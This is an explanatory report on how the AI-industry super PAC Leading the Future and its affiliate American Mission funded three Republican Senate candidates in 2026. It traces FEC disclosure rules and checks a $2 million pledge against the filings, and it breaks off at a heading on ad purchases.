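# Leading the Future's $2 million for Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, 2026

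## Leading the Future and the rules for super PAC spending

Leading the Future is an American super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. AI executives and investors launched it in August 2025 to elect politicians who favour light, nationwide regulation of AI. In late May 2026 it pledged to spend $2 million supporting three Republican candidates for the US Senate endorsed by President Trump: Julia Letlow in Louisiana, Kurt Alme in Montana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. Such a pledge is a statement to the press and has no legal force. Readers can check it against filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that collects campaign finance reports, but the filings are hard to understand without knowing how the group moves its money and which spending it has to disclose.

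### Founders, donors and two sets of totals

Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reprints the launch statement, which lists as supporters the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife Anna; the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale; and the AI company Perplexity. The strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run Leading the Future. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm that works for much of the Republican leadership in Congress. Vlasto worked for Democrats, as press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. He also had a role at Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (2025).

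Leading the Future's donor base is narrower than its list of supporters suggests. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the period to 31 December 2025 lists $50.1 million in contributions. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million in August, which the report attributes equally to its co-founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Brockmans gave $12.5 million each in September, and Perplexity gave $100,000. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 lists one more contribution, another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, split the same way. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans therefore account for all but $100,000 of the $75.1 million in contributions reported through the end of March, when the committee had $51.1 million in cash.

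The group announces much larger totals. It told reporters that the whole operation, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 and held $70 million in cash, NOTUS (2026) reported. By April 2026 the announced total was more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Some of the gap must be money raised by groups that do not report their donors to the FEC, and some is probably pledges. Between January and April the announced total rose by around $15 million, while the parent committee alone received $25 million in new contributions. This would be odd if the $125 million counted only money already received, but it makes sense if the figure included commitments that donors paid later. In its launch statement, the group had described "more than $100 million" as already "committed".

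The group could afford its $2 million Senate pledge, which was about 4 per cent of the cash that the parent committee held at the end of March.

### The goal in Congress, and the rival network

Leading the Future wants a national framework, meaning a single federal law on AI that would override state AI laws. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), its stated main goal is to elect candidates of both parties who support a federal policy and so prevent a state-by-state one. NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI legislation.

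In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto denied that the group opposes state laws and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act, which makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. The group's record on the act suggests that it can accept a state law once the law is mild enough. It came to support the act after Governor Kathy Hochul had won weaker reporting requirements and changes to the penalties, and it still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had pushed for the tougher version.

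Congress has so far refused to override the states on AI. NOTUS reports that two attempts failed in 2025 against opposition from both parties. Such a bill is harder to pass in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes in practice. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* makes this point about AI rules in general. A group that wants a national framework therefore has reason to help elect friendly senators wherever it can, including in seats that no one expects to change party.

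The Public First network began a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). It backs candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws, although its co-founder Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, told CNBC that he could accept an override as part of a comprehensive federal law. The network consists of a central nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values for Republicans, which the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. The AI company Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced, and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift may be used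 to influence an election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Critics of the company suspect that the rules it favours would also help its business. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). This is also an announced total, and little of the money was in the network's super PACs. Defending Our Values, for example, ended June with nearly $315,000.

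### From the parent to the affiliates

Leading the Future collects large donations and passes them to two other super PACs, American Mission for Republican candidates and Think Big for Democratic ones, which buy the election advertising in their own names. On 4 June 2026, after the Senate pledge, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still listed no direct spending by Leading the Future for or against candidates. Anyone tracing money for Letlow, Alme or Hern has to look up American Mission, FEC number C00916692.

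The parent's two filings list the transfers through March. The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | Build American AI | $500,000 |
| 15 December 2025 | American Mission and Think Big | $5 million each |
| 24 February 2026 | American Mission and Think Big | $5 million each |
| 4 March 2026 | American Mission Florida, a state committee | $3 million |
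| April to June 2026 | American Mission and Think Big | $10 million each |

American Mission had received $20 million from its parent, Leading the Future, by midsummer. The only other contribution it received in 2025 was $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises. Think Big also gets nearly all its money from Leading the Future, which had supplied $24.5 million of the $25.03 million Think Big had raised by 14 October 2026, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Leading the Future itself still had $31.5 million after the second-quarter transfers.

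Build American AI, which handles the network's advocacy, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit and does not have to disclose its donors, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explained when the group launched. NOTUS reported that the parent gave it $5 million in 2025, but the parent's filing lists only $500,000. The parent spent $11.04 million over the whole period, $10 million of it on the two super PACs, so it could not have given the nonprofit $5 million in that time. In November 2025 the network announced a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy, with Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, as its spokesman, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025). The parent's reports show no further payment to the nonprofit through March 2026. If the campaign cost close to $10 million,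 someone else paid for most of it, and the public cannot find out who.

The network later added Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who support data centres, which began running ads in mid-October. By December the network's direct election spending had reached $37.6 million across 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Half went to support Republicans and 28 per cent to support Democrats. The rest paid for attacks on Democrats, nearly all of them on Bores.

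### What the law allows and what it makes public

Super PACs date from 2010. In January of that year, the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections. Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* recounts how a related case, *SpeechNow v. Federal Election Commission*, and decisions by the FEC then led to the new type of committee. The FEC's *AO 2010-11* (2010) confirmed that such a committee may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees. It may not give any of the money to a federal candidate or a party. The three candidates therefore receive none of the $2 million that Leading the Future pledges, and another committee in the network buys advertising on their behalf.

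That kind of purchase is legally called an independent expenditure. An archived FEC page, *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*, defines it as spending that expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified federal candidate. The spender may not act in concert with the candidate, the campaign or a party, or at their request or suggestion. The law does not limit the amount of independent expenditures.

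Speedy disclosure is the price. Besides its regular reports, a committee has to file a quick one whenever its independent expenditures pass a threshold, and the FEC's *Independent expenditures* gives two deadlines:

- Up to the 20th day before an election, spending of $10,000 or more requires a 48-hour report, due by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the second day after the advertisement reaches the public.
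- After the 20th day, and until 24 hours before the election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the report is due by 11:59 p.m. on the following day.

The time limit for reporting starts when the advertisement goes out, regardless of when the committee paid for it. Within each calendar year, the committee totals its spending separately for each office and each election, so spending on the same candidate in the primary and the general election is counted separately. Spending for a candidate and against that candidate's opponent counts toward the same total. For example, $6,000 supporting a candidate and $5,000 opposing a rival in one Senate primary would together trigger a 48-hour report. Separate totals help anyone checking a pledge because the committee has to assign each payment to a particular election.

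American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) of 10 June lists two payments in the Oklahoma Senate race, $101,980.44 and $118,636.11, with Hern as the candidate. Each entry gives the dates, the purpose (media placement, text messages, media production) and the payee, Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. The report does not show where the money went after it reached the payee, and Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* concerns a complaint about that kind of omission.

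A nonprofit such as Build American AI can stay outside this system. NOTUS explains that it may run "issue ads" that name a candidate and comment on the candidate's record, and that if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to file an annual return with the tax authorities showing the total it raised. The FEC's quick reports are therefore a good record of what American Mission spent on open support for the three Senate candidates, but they would not include an issue ad by the nonprofit that praised one of them.

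### The Fairshake model and safe seats

The network copies Fairshake's design, including its separate committees for each party. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to CNBC, and Congress afterwards passed a major bill on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. Sledge describes the method as raising an enormous sum, then spending it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules and to reward allies or possible allies in both parties.

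The method also has a cheaper half, which matters more for the three Senate races. Citation Needed's founder, Molly White, calls it a strategy of backing the winners. A super PAC spreads fairly small sums over many candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards their loyalty and raises its own success rate. The 2026 results fit this description closely. Fairshake's spokesman advertised 86 wins in 93 races. White (2026) sorted the races by how close they were in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to backing candidates who lost.

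Leading the Future had a similar record by the end of June. By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face theirs. That is weak evidence of influence unless the favourites are separated from the rest, but the record may still help the group sway other politicians. White argued to Michigan Public that these groups spend largely to send those politicians a message, and a politician deciding how to vote on an AI bill may not ask how many of the 25 needed the help. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

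In a primary, voters choose a party's candidate for the November election. In some states, the top two candidates go to a runoff if nobody wins a majority. Where one party reliably wins in November, the winner of its primary is very likely to take the seat. This is true of Democrats in the Manhattan district where Bores ran, and of Republicans in Oklahoma and Louisiana. Going into 2026, Oklahoma had last elected a Democrat to the Senate in 1990 and Louisiana in 2008. Montana had done so as recently as 2018, so a Republican nominee there was somewhat more likely to lose in November.

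## What was pledged and how the three candidates were chosen

Fox News (2026) first reported the pledge. Leading the Future promised to spend $2 million on Letlow, Alme and Hern, and said that $1.5 million of it would be "deployed immediately". It promised another $750,000 to support two House primary candidates, Representative Jay Obernolte in California's 23rd district and Amanda McKinney in Washington's 4th. The money would pay for broadcast, cable, streaming and other digital advertising, direct mail and text messages.

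The announcement probably came on Friday 22 May 2026 or within a few days of it. Fox reported that Louisiana's 16 May primary had taken place the previous week, and Miller's *Leading the Future* (2026) had summarized the pledge on an investment website by 26 May. Leading the Future endorsed Letlow and Hern on 22 May, which is consistent with both reports.

Fox's story contains several errors that could mislead anyone using it to search the records. It misspelled Moffatt's and Bores's surnames, called McKinney "Angela", and gave the retiring Washington congressman Dan Newhouse the first name Jim. It also said Senator Steve Daines had withdrawn from the Montana race the previous year, but he withdrew in early March 2026, minutes before the filing deadline for the June primary. And it described the Oklahoma race as a contest for the last two years of Senator Markwayne Mullin's term. That term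 ends in January 2027, so the winner in November gets a full six years, which would make Hern much more useful to a group seeking Senate votes than Fox's account suggests.

### What the announcement left open

Leading the Future did not say how it would divide the money. Equal shares would be about $667,000 per candidate, including $500,000 immediately. That is close to what the group had been spending on individual House candidates. It put at least $500,000 into each of three House primaries in Texas and North Carolina in March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), and $1.1 million into two more in Georgia, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). But a Senate candidate has to reach a whole state, so a House-sized budget would be spread thin in Louisiana, which has six House districts, and Oklahoma, which has five.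 Montana has only two. The group may not have intended equal shares, since Letlow still had a runoff to win and so had the most obvious use for the money.

"Deployed" is also vague. It could mean that Leading the Future had transferred the money to American Mission, that American Mission had reserved airtime or paid the firm that places its ads, or that the ads were already running. The FEC's deadlines run from an ad's release, so money the group considered deployed in May could appear in filings weeks later without anyone having misled Fox.

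The word "immediately" is more informative, because little time remained before the elections. Montana held its primary on 2 June, eleven days after the endorsements of Letlow and Hern. Oklahoma's primary followed on 16 June and the Louisiana runoff on 27 June. Advertising meant to help a candidate win the nomination had to run before those dates.

The remaining $500,000 had no timetable. Fox described the whole package as an investment in "upcoming Senate and House primaries", which would mean spending all of it before the nominations. But Leading the Future told Fox that it wanted its candidates "defined early", a phrase that fits a general election campaign better than a primary less than two weeks away. The group had been more specific about Kentucky, where it announced $750,000 for Representative Andy Barr's Senate campaign. Axios reported that this spending began during the Republican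 primary and would continue through the general election. Without a similar statement for Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, whether an ad that ran after a candidate won the nomination would fit the pledge depends on whether one accepts Fox's description or the group's.

The group also did not say whether the $2 million covered only praise for its candidates or also attacks on their opponents, or whether its nonprofit's issue ads would count toward that amount.

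### Three favourites with Trump's backing

Leading the Future did not explain why it chose each candidate. Its stated mission, as quoted by WYSU (2026), is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China pull ahead in AI or delay the technology's benefits, along with the people who support such policies. This gives little indication of which of several friendly Republicans the group would pick. Without published criteria, the best guide is what Letlow, Alme and Hern had in common in late May.

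Trump endorsed all three candidates. In Louisiana, Letlow, a congresswoman since 2021, already had his endorsement when she entered the race on 20 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Backed Letlow Seeks to Oust Louisiana GOP Sen. Cassidy* (2026). The incumbent, Bill Cassidy, had voted to convict Trump at his second impeachment trial. In Oklahoma, Trump endorsed Hern on 13 March, and the other Republicans who seemed to be considering a run then said they would stay out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hern Sees Himself Replacing Mullin as House-Senate Go-Between* (2026). In Montana, Daines, the departing senator, endorsed Alme, a former US attorney, when Daines withdrew from the race. The Forward Party, a small party that supports Alme's independent opponent, says this happened eight minutes before the filing deadline. The timing left other Republicans almost no chance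 to enter.

The endorsements largely explain why all three were also favourites. Hern and Alme had little serious competition for the nomination. Letlow was less secure because, although she had finished first on 16 May and Cassidy was out, she still had to beat the state treasurer, John Fleming, in a runoff. Before the primary, Emerson College Polling's *Plurality think Letlow is the candidate most supportive of Trump agenda* had found that 42 per cent of likely Republican voters viewed Fleming favourably and 15 per cent unfavourably, against 40 and 31 per cent for Letlow. Her advantage was her association with Trump, as 41 per cent in the same poll thought she would be the most supportive of the administration's agenda, against 26 per cent for Fleming. Fox still described her as the front-runner for both the runoff and November.

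Leading the Future endorsed Julia Letlow two days after her campaign's *GOP Senators Rally Behind Trump-Endorsed Julia Letlow After Dominant Primary Win* (2026) announced endorsements from five Republican senators on 20 May.

Montana was the least safe of the three seats. Bodnar, the independent there, had raised more money than any other candidate and submitted nearly 30,000 signatures to get on the ballot, according to the Forward Party, which is his ally and has reason to stress such figures. Even so, Alme was the only one of the three candidates who did not look almost certain to win the general election.

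### What the candidates had done on AI

Leading the Future announced its support for Obernolte together with the Senate candidates. It told Fox that its investment in him reflected the importance of backing "proven legislative champions" who had already shown leadership on AI. The description is fair, since Obernolte has spent years on AI and wants a nationwide framework with rules suited to each sector, as he explained in Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026). Fox quoted no comparable claim about any of the Senate candidates.

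Letlow and Hern did have one relevant vote, on the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's large package of tax and spending measures, which the House passed on 22 May 2025. It included a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Representative Rich McCormick defended the moratorium in Route Fifty's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regs aims to level the playing field* (2025) as a way to spare smaller developers a jumble of rules. The moratorium went further than the network's stated goal of a national framework, because it would have blocked enforcement of state laws without first replacing them with federal rules.

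Letlow voted for the bill and gave her reasons the same day in *Letlow Statement on House Passage of Trump Agenda* (2025). She cited a higher standard deduction, a larger child tax credit and an end to taxes on tips and overtime, but did not mention AI.

Hern must have voted for the bill, because he is not among the five Republicans who didn't. The bill passed by 215 votes to 214, with 215 Republicans in favour, two against and one voting present, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025). The Blaze's *Trump's 'big, beautiful bill' narrowly passes the House* names those three and two more Republicans who did not vote. Hern also spoke for the bill in the floor debate and celebrated its passage. In a statement from his office, *One Big, Beautiful Bill Passes the House*, he took credit for two provisions that began as his own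 bills. One let families use tax-advantaged education accounts for more kinds of schooling. The other came from his WIRED Act, which is unrelated to technology, and put a fee on certain money transfers out of the country.

These votes are weak evidence of what either of them thought about AI. Nearly every House Republican voted the same way on a bill that was mainly about taxes, and some did not know it contained the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote afterwards that she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there", according to The Dispatch (2025). Even Obernolte later called the moratorium "a messaging amendment" that its supporters had not expected to get out of committee.

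The Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1, on an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, according to her *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*. At least two of the three senators whose seats Letlow, Alme and Hern were seeking must therefore have voted against the moratorium. A vote that lopsided is no better guide to individual opinions than the House vote was. Hern had supported the package with the AI provision, and he also voted for the final bill without it on 3 July, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *House votes for One Big, Beautiful Bill Act, codifying the Trump Agenda* (2025).

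Letlow and Hern had little else to offer the industry. Letlow sat on the Appropriations Committee, which can affect AI programmes by setting federal agencies' spending, but other committees would write most of a national framework. In July 2026 she welcomed Meta's $50 billion data centre expansion in Richland Parish. Her *Letlow Statement on Meta Expansion in Northeast Louisiana* (2026) praised the jobs it would create and Meta's promise to cover the full cost so that electricity customers would not have to. Leading the Future would have liked the statement, but it came seven weeks after the endorsement and was more about a large employer in her state than about AI regulation.

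Hern chaired the House Republican Policy Committee in 2025, which gave him some influence over the party's positions. At a fundraiser in the week of the pledge, he presented himself as an experienced fiscal conservative (Davis, 2026, *Hern Talks Senate Bid While in Bartlesville*).

Alme had never served in Congress, so he had not voted on the moratorium or any other federal AI bill. He may have expressed views on AI elsewhere, but Leading the Future cited none when it announced its support.

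### Recruiting allies or joining likely winners

Moffatt gave Fox one reason for backing all three candidates. Leading the Future was looking for places where its money could "cultivate a deep bench of pro-innovation leaders in Congress" who understood AI's economic benefits and the need for a national framework. He had told Fox News much the same in April about a different set of candidates. The reason explains what Leading the Future wants from Congress, but because it applies to both sets, it doesn't explain why the group preferred these three to other Republicans.

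This account of the group's purpose is believable. A senator who takes office in January 2027 will serve through six years of attempts to pass a national AI framework. The group could also guess how a candidate would vote even if that candidate had no long record on AI. The Trump administration has proposed its own national framework, and House Republican leaders have promised to enact it, according to Power 107's *House Republican leaders back White House AI framework*. Candidates who owe much of their position to Trump will find it awkward to oppose him on this. His endorsement probably predicts their votes on AI better than anything they did in 2025, though some Republicans, including Greene and Blackburn, have broken with their party over state AI laws before.

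The same reasoning weakens the claim that the group was recruiting anyone. If Hern was going to win with Trump's support and then vote with Trump on AI, he would vote for the framework whether or not Leading the Future spent anything. The money could still buy the goodwill of a senator who remembers who helped him and takes the group's call when Congress is settling the details of a bill. Those details could be worth billions to AI companies, which may be reason enough to spend the money.

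Hern's case also suggests that a candidate's views on AI had little to do with the choice. The rival Public First network supported him too. By Transformer's count, its super PAC Defending Our Values spent $808,341 on him, compared with American Mission's $473,518. The two networks have opposing aims, so it is unlikely that both chose him for a clear record on AI. Each probably expected him to become a senator and wanted to be on good terms with him. Each may also have thought his views were still open to influence.

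Leading the Future has been flexible about such views in other races. On 8 May, Axios reported that the group had endorsed three House Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, all of whom had said that AI needs regulation for reasons including privacy, security and jobs. The endorsements are consistent with the group's stated aim, because a candidate can want regulation and still prefer that the federal government do it. But they also mean that the group required little of candidates in order to endorse them.

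The timing in Louisiana also suggests that Leading the Future based its choice on who was likely to hold power. Letlow had been a candidate with Trump's endorsement since January, but the group did not endorse her until six days after Cassidy lost. It may have waited because it needs votes in the Senate and so had good reason not to campaign against a sitting senator who might keep his seat. That reason has nothing to do with which candidate had the better ideas about AI.

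The group does sometimes back candidates who lose, such as the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., whom it supported in an Illinois Democratic primary in March. It also fought Bores purely over AI policy. But it spent cautiously in the autumn, when it could have targeted seats that either party might win. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races while its network reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept.

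A wish to back likely winners is therefore the better explanation for Leading the Future's choice of these three candidates, and its campaign for a national framework explains why it wanted allies in the Senate. Letlow fits this explanation least well. She was the favourite, but her opponent, Fleming, had a real chance of winning, and by backing her the group risked starting on bad terms with him if he became a senator.

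## Checking the pledge against the federal filings

By early July 2026, American Mission had reported spending about $1.43 million to support Letlow, Hern and Alme. This was a little less than the $1.5 million that Leading the Future said it would spend immediately, and well short of the full $2 million. Later spending on Letlow probably raised the total to about $1.93 million by the November election. These figures take some work to establish because the FEC doesn't tally pledges, and websites that track AI money sometimes assign a payment to the wrong election or candidate.

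The same check works for any super PAC's pledge:

1. Write down what the group promised: the sum, the candidates and any deadline. Here the $750,000 for two House candidates in the same announcement has to be left out.
2. Find the committee that buys the ads, in this case American Mission.
3. Collect that committee's 24/48-hour reports and list every payment on its own line, with the candidate, the date and the election.
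4. Remove repeats. An amended report replaces the original, and the committee's regular reports list the same payments again.
5. Add up the payments for each candidate, keeping those made before the nomination apart from those made after it.

### Reading a report: Hern's money

American Mission's report from the evening of 10 June, for example, lists two payments for Hern, each with two dates. The first is the date American Mission paid the money or committed to paying it, which was 5 June for one payment and 8 June for the other. The second is the date the ads reached the public, which was 9 June for both. The (later) public date is the one to use because it shows whether voters could have seen an ad before they voted. Oklahoma's primary was on 16 June, so voters had a week to see these ads.

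The form also has a box for the committee's total spending that year on the same office and election. For Hern the total was $220,616.55, the sum of the two payments, so American Mission had reported nothing earlier in that primary. The total can also show that a search has missed a report. On 26 July American Mission reported one payment of $276,802.78 for Harriet Hageman, a Senate candidate in Wyoming, but gave its total for the year as $333,254.41. It must already have reported another $56,451.63 for her.

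The grand total at the end of the 10 June report, $550,701.24, cannot be used to check the pledge because it includes $330,084.69 for Barry Moore, who was in a Senate runoff in Alabama. The grand total is two and a half times the actual amount for Hern.

Trackers also list the date they recorded each payment. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), which logged new filings until at least 22 June, entered Hern's money on 11 June. The delay does not matter for Hern, but for Alme it affects whether the money appears to have arrived in time to help him win the nomination.

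American Mission spent another $252,901 on ads and text messages for Hern on 2 July, sixteen days after he won the primary, according to Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*, which assigns the spending to the general election. That brought the group's spending on Hern to $473,518, the same total Transformer reported in late July based on two filings.

By August, though, Transformer's results page for the Oklahoma primary showed only $252,902 for Hern. It counted the July money, which paid for an ad that first ran on 2 July and so cannot have influenced the 16 June vote, and left out the June money that had gone into the primary. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that its software fetches new filings every six hours and replaces a filing when the committee amends it, but evidently this does not guarantee that every payment ends up on the right page.

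American Mission's spending on Hern then stayed the same for months. On 8 October, Citation Needed put the two AI super PACs' combined spending on him at $1,281,858. Subtracting the rival network's $808,341 still leaves $473,517 for American Mission.

### Letlow's three sums

On 19 June Transformer listed $467,138 in spending for Letlow, from a single filing. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* had logged the same spending on 17 June as American Mission's first in Louisiana, in an entry that caught up on several days of filings. The ads probably came out around 12 June. Citation Needed sorts payments by spending date and lists no payment of $467,138 from 15 June onwards. It does list two later payments for Letlow, $111,136 on 18 June and $88,913 on 25 June, both for the 27 June runoff.

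The three sums can be added together because the largest, $467,138, is very unlikely to be a running total that includes the other two. It was on record before either of the later payments. Spending figures from Citation Needed also suggest that the sums are separate. On 23 July it put all spending on Letlow by the industry super PACs it follows at about $1 million, including $350,000 from Fellowship PAC, which the crypto industry funds. American Mission's three sums come to $667,187, and adding Fellowship's money gives $1,017,187. If the first sum had included the two smaller payments, the total would have been about $817,000.

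The $667,187 is within $600 of one third of $2 million, so Leading the Future may have budgeted equal shares for its three candidates. But Hern and Alme each received much less than a third.

### Alme's money and the confusion with Flint

The date of the payment for Alme is the hardest to establish. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* first listed it on 19 June, at $286,000. Taken at face value, that date is more than two weeks after Montana's 2 June primary, too late to help Alme win the nomination.

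The money listed under Alme's name in June was probably spent in late May. American Mission also supported Aaron Flint, a Republican running for the House in Montana's 1st district, and on 25 May the same log showed his total rising from $590,000 to $877,000. But Citation Needed listed American Mission's spending on him as $590,428 on 23 October, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gave the same figure after the election. About $287,000 had therefore been added to Flint's total and later removed. Allowing for rounding, the same amount appeared under Alme's name in June.

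The date also fits, because it is three days after Leading the Future endorsed Letlow and Hern, and the same log entry includes the first spending on Obernolte, one of the two House candidates in the announcement. A mid-June payment should appear in Citation Needed's dated list, but that list has nothing for Alme between 15 June and 2 July.

On 8 June, Citation Needed still showed no spending by any AI committee in the Montana Senate race. If American Mission had correctly reported ads for Alme in May, they should have appeared there. The simplest explanation is that the original report named Flint or his district by mistake and American Mission amended it in mid-June. That would account for the jump in Flint's total, the empty Senate page on 8 June and Alme's appearance on 19 June. This is a reconstruction, which could be checked against the report that American Mission filed for Montana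 around 25 May and any amendment to it.

The $590,428 for Flint does not belong in the total, because Leading the Future announced its support for him in a separate pledge on 7 April. Someone searching American Mission's filings by state could easily include him by mistake, which would raise the total by early July from $1.43 million to $2.02 million and make the Senate pledge seem to have been kept in full.

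Transformer's figure for Flint also has a problem. Its page on his primary gives $428,924, from one filing. That amount matches the first payment for him in April but omits the mailings that followed.

### The total

| Date of the ads | Candidate | Amount | Election | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably about 25 May | Alme | about $286,000 | Primary, 2 June | $0.29 million |
| 9 June | Hern | $220,617 | Primary, 16 June | $0.51 million |
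| About 12 June | Letlow | $467,138 | Runoff, 27 June | $0.97 million |
| 18 June | Letlow | $111,136 | Runoff, 27 June | $1.08 million |
| 25 June | Letlow | $88,913 | Runoff, 27 June | $1.17 million |
| 2 July | Hern | $252,901 | General, 3 November | $1.43 million |
| After 23 July | Letlow | up to $506,197 | Probably general, 3 November | up to $1.93 million |

The last row is an inference. By 6 December, Citation Needed's figure for combined spending on Letlow by American Mission and Fellowship PAC had risen to $1,523,384 and now covered the general election. Citation Needed did not split the figure between the two PACs. If Fellowship spent nothing beyond its $350,000, American Mission spent $1,173,384, which is $506,197 more than it had spent by the runoff. If Fellowship paid for all of the increase, American Mission's total for the three candidates stays at $1.43 million.

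American Mission probably paid for most of the increase. Stan, citing WIRED, reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and Louisiana had looked like one. The group also had a reason to return to the state, as the contest tightened in the autumn and drew in Republican money, attack ads and a last-minute rally by Trump (Cherry, 2026, *GOP grows anxious over Jamie Davis in Louisiana Senate race*). The size of the increase also points to American Mission, since Leading the Future had held back $500,000 of its pledge in May without saying when it would spend it. But if the group returned to Louisiana because its candidate was in trouble in October, it was not necessarily carrying out a plan it made in May.

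Any spending on Hern after 8 October, or on Alme after June, would raise the total further.

### Why the sums differ from the promise

On 2 July American Mission was about $73,000, or 5 per cent, short of $1.5 million. Ordinary costs could explain the gap, because the quick reports leave out polling, legal work and general consulting, which a group may well count as part of its spending on a race.

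The word "immediately" is harder to reconcile with the filings. By 5 June, two weeks after the endorsements of Letlow and Hern, ads had probably run only for Alme, and total spending on the three candidates did not pass $1 million until 18 June. The statement could still be accurate if "deployed" meant only transferred or reserved, but outsiders cannot check this. The $10 million transfer to American Mission that Axios reported for the second quarter does not settle the question, because the network could spend that money on any Republican.

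Fox News presented the pledge as money for upcoming primaries. On that reading, only American Mission's spending before the nominations were settled counts, which was about $1.17 million, or 59 per cent of the $2 million. If the ads for Alme in fact ran after 2 June, the total falls to about $888,000, or 44 per cent.

Leading the Future usually met its pledges. According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, it pledged $500,000 in March to Clay Fuller, a House candidate in Georgia, and American Mission had spent $687,000 on him by 2 April. In April it announced $1.5 million for Flint and two other House candidates, Jim Kingston in Georgia and Chris McGowan in Iowa. American Mission spent about $1.55 million on Kingston and Flint alone. Spending on the House half of the May announcement also exceeded the promised $750,000, with $260,000 for Obernolte and $564,000 for McKinney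 by 11 June. This record suggests that the group planned to spend what it announced, which makes it more likely that something specific happened to the Senate money.

Late filing is a poor explanation for a payment still missing from the filings in October, because a delay that long would break the FEC's deadlines.

Spending through the nonprofit Build American AI is a better explanation. On 20 May, just before the Senate pledge, Leading the Future endorsed sixteen Republican state legislators. According to the same tracker, it supported them with issue ads from Build American AI, whose cost does not appear in any public filing. It could have done the same for Hern or Alme. According to the tracker, its totals are "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because of spending like this. However, there is no direct evidence that the nonprofit ran such ads in the three Senate races, and Leading the Future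 would have had an obvious interest in pointing to them.

The total most likely stayed at $1.43 million through the summer because the network changed its plans. Alme won his nomination within two weeks of the announcement and Hern within four, so there was less reason to keep spending on them. The network had more reason to spend on other Senate races. American Mission paid for ads for Moore in June and for Hageman in July, and in the autumn two super PACs in the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate in South Carolina, who lost. The industry was also becoming more cautious. Sledge found that the two AI networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and then cut back sharply as public anger over data centres and jobs grew.

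Leading the Future had enough money to make up the shortfall. By Stan's account, it finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, about 35 times what it would have needed in July to bring its spending on the three candidates up to $2 million.

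## What the money bought and who was paid

In May, Leading the Future promised to reach voters through television, streaming and other digital ads, direct mail and text messages. American Mission reported buying ads and texts for Hern and ads for Letlow. It gave little further detail in its filings, and the only company it named in Hern's race has a rented mailbox in Nevada as its address.

### Ads, texts and a probable commission

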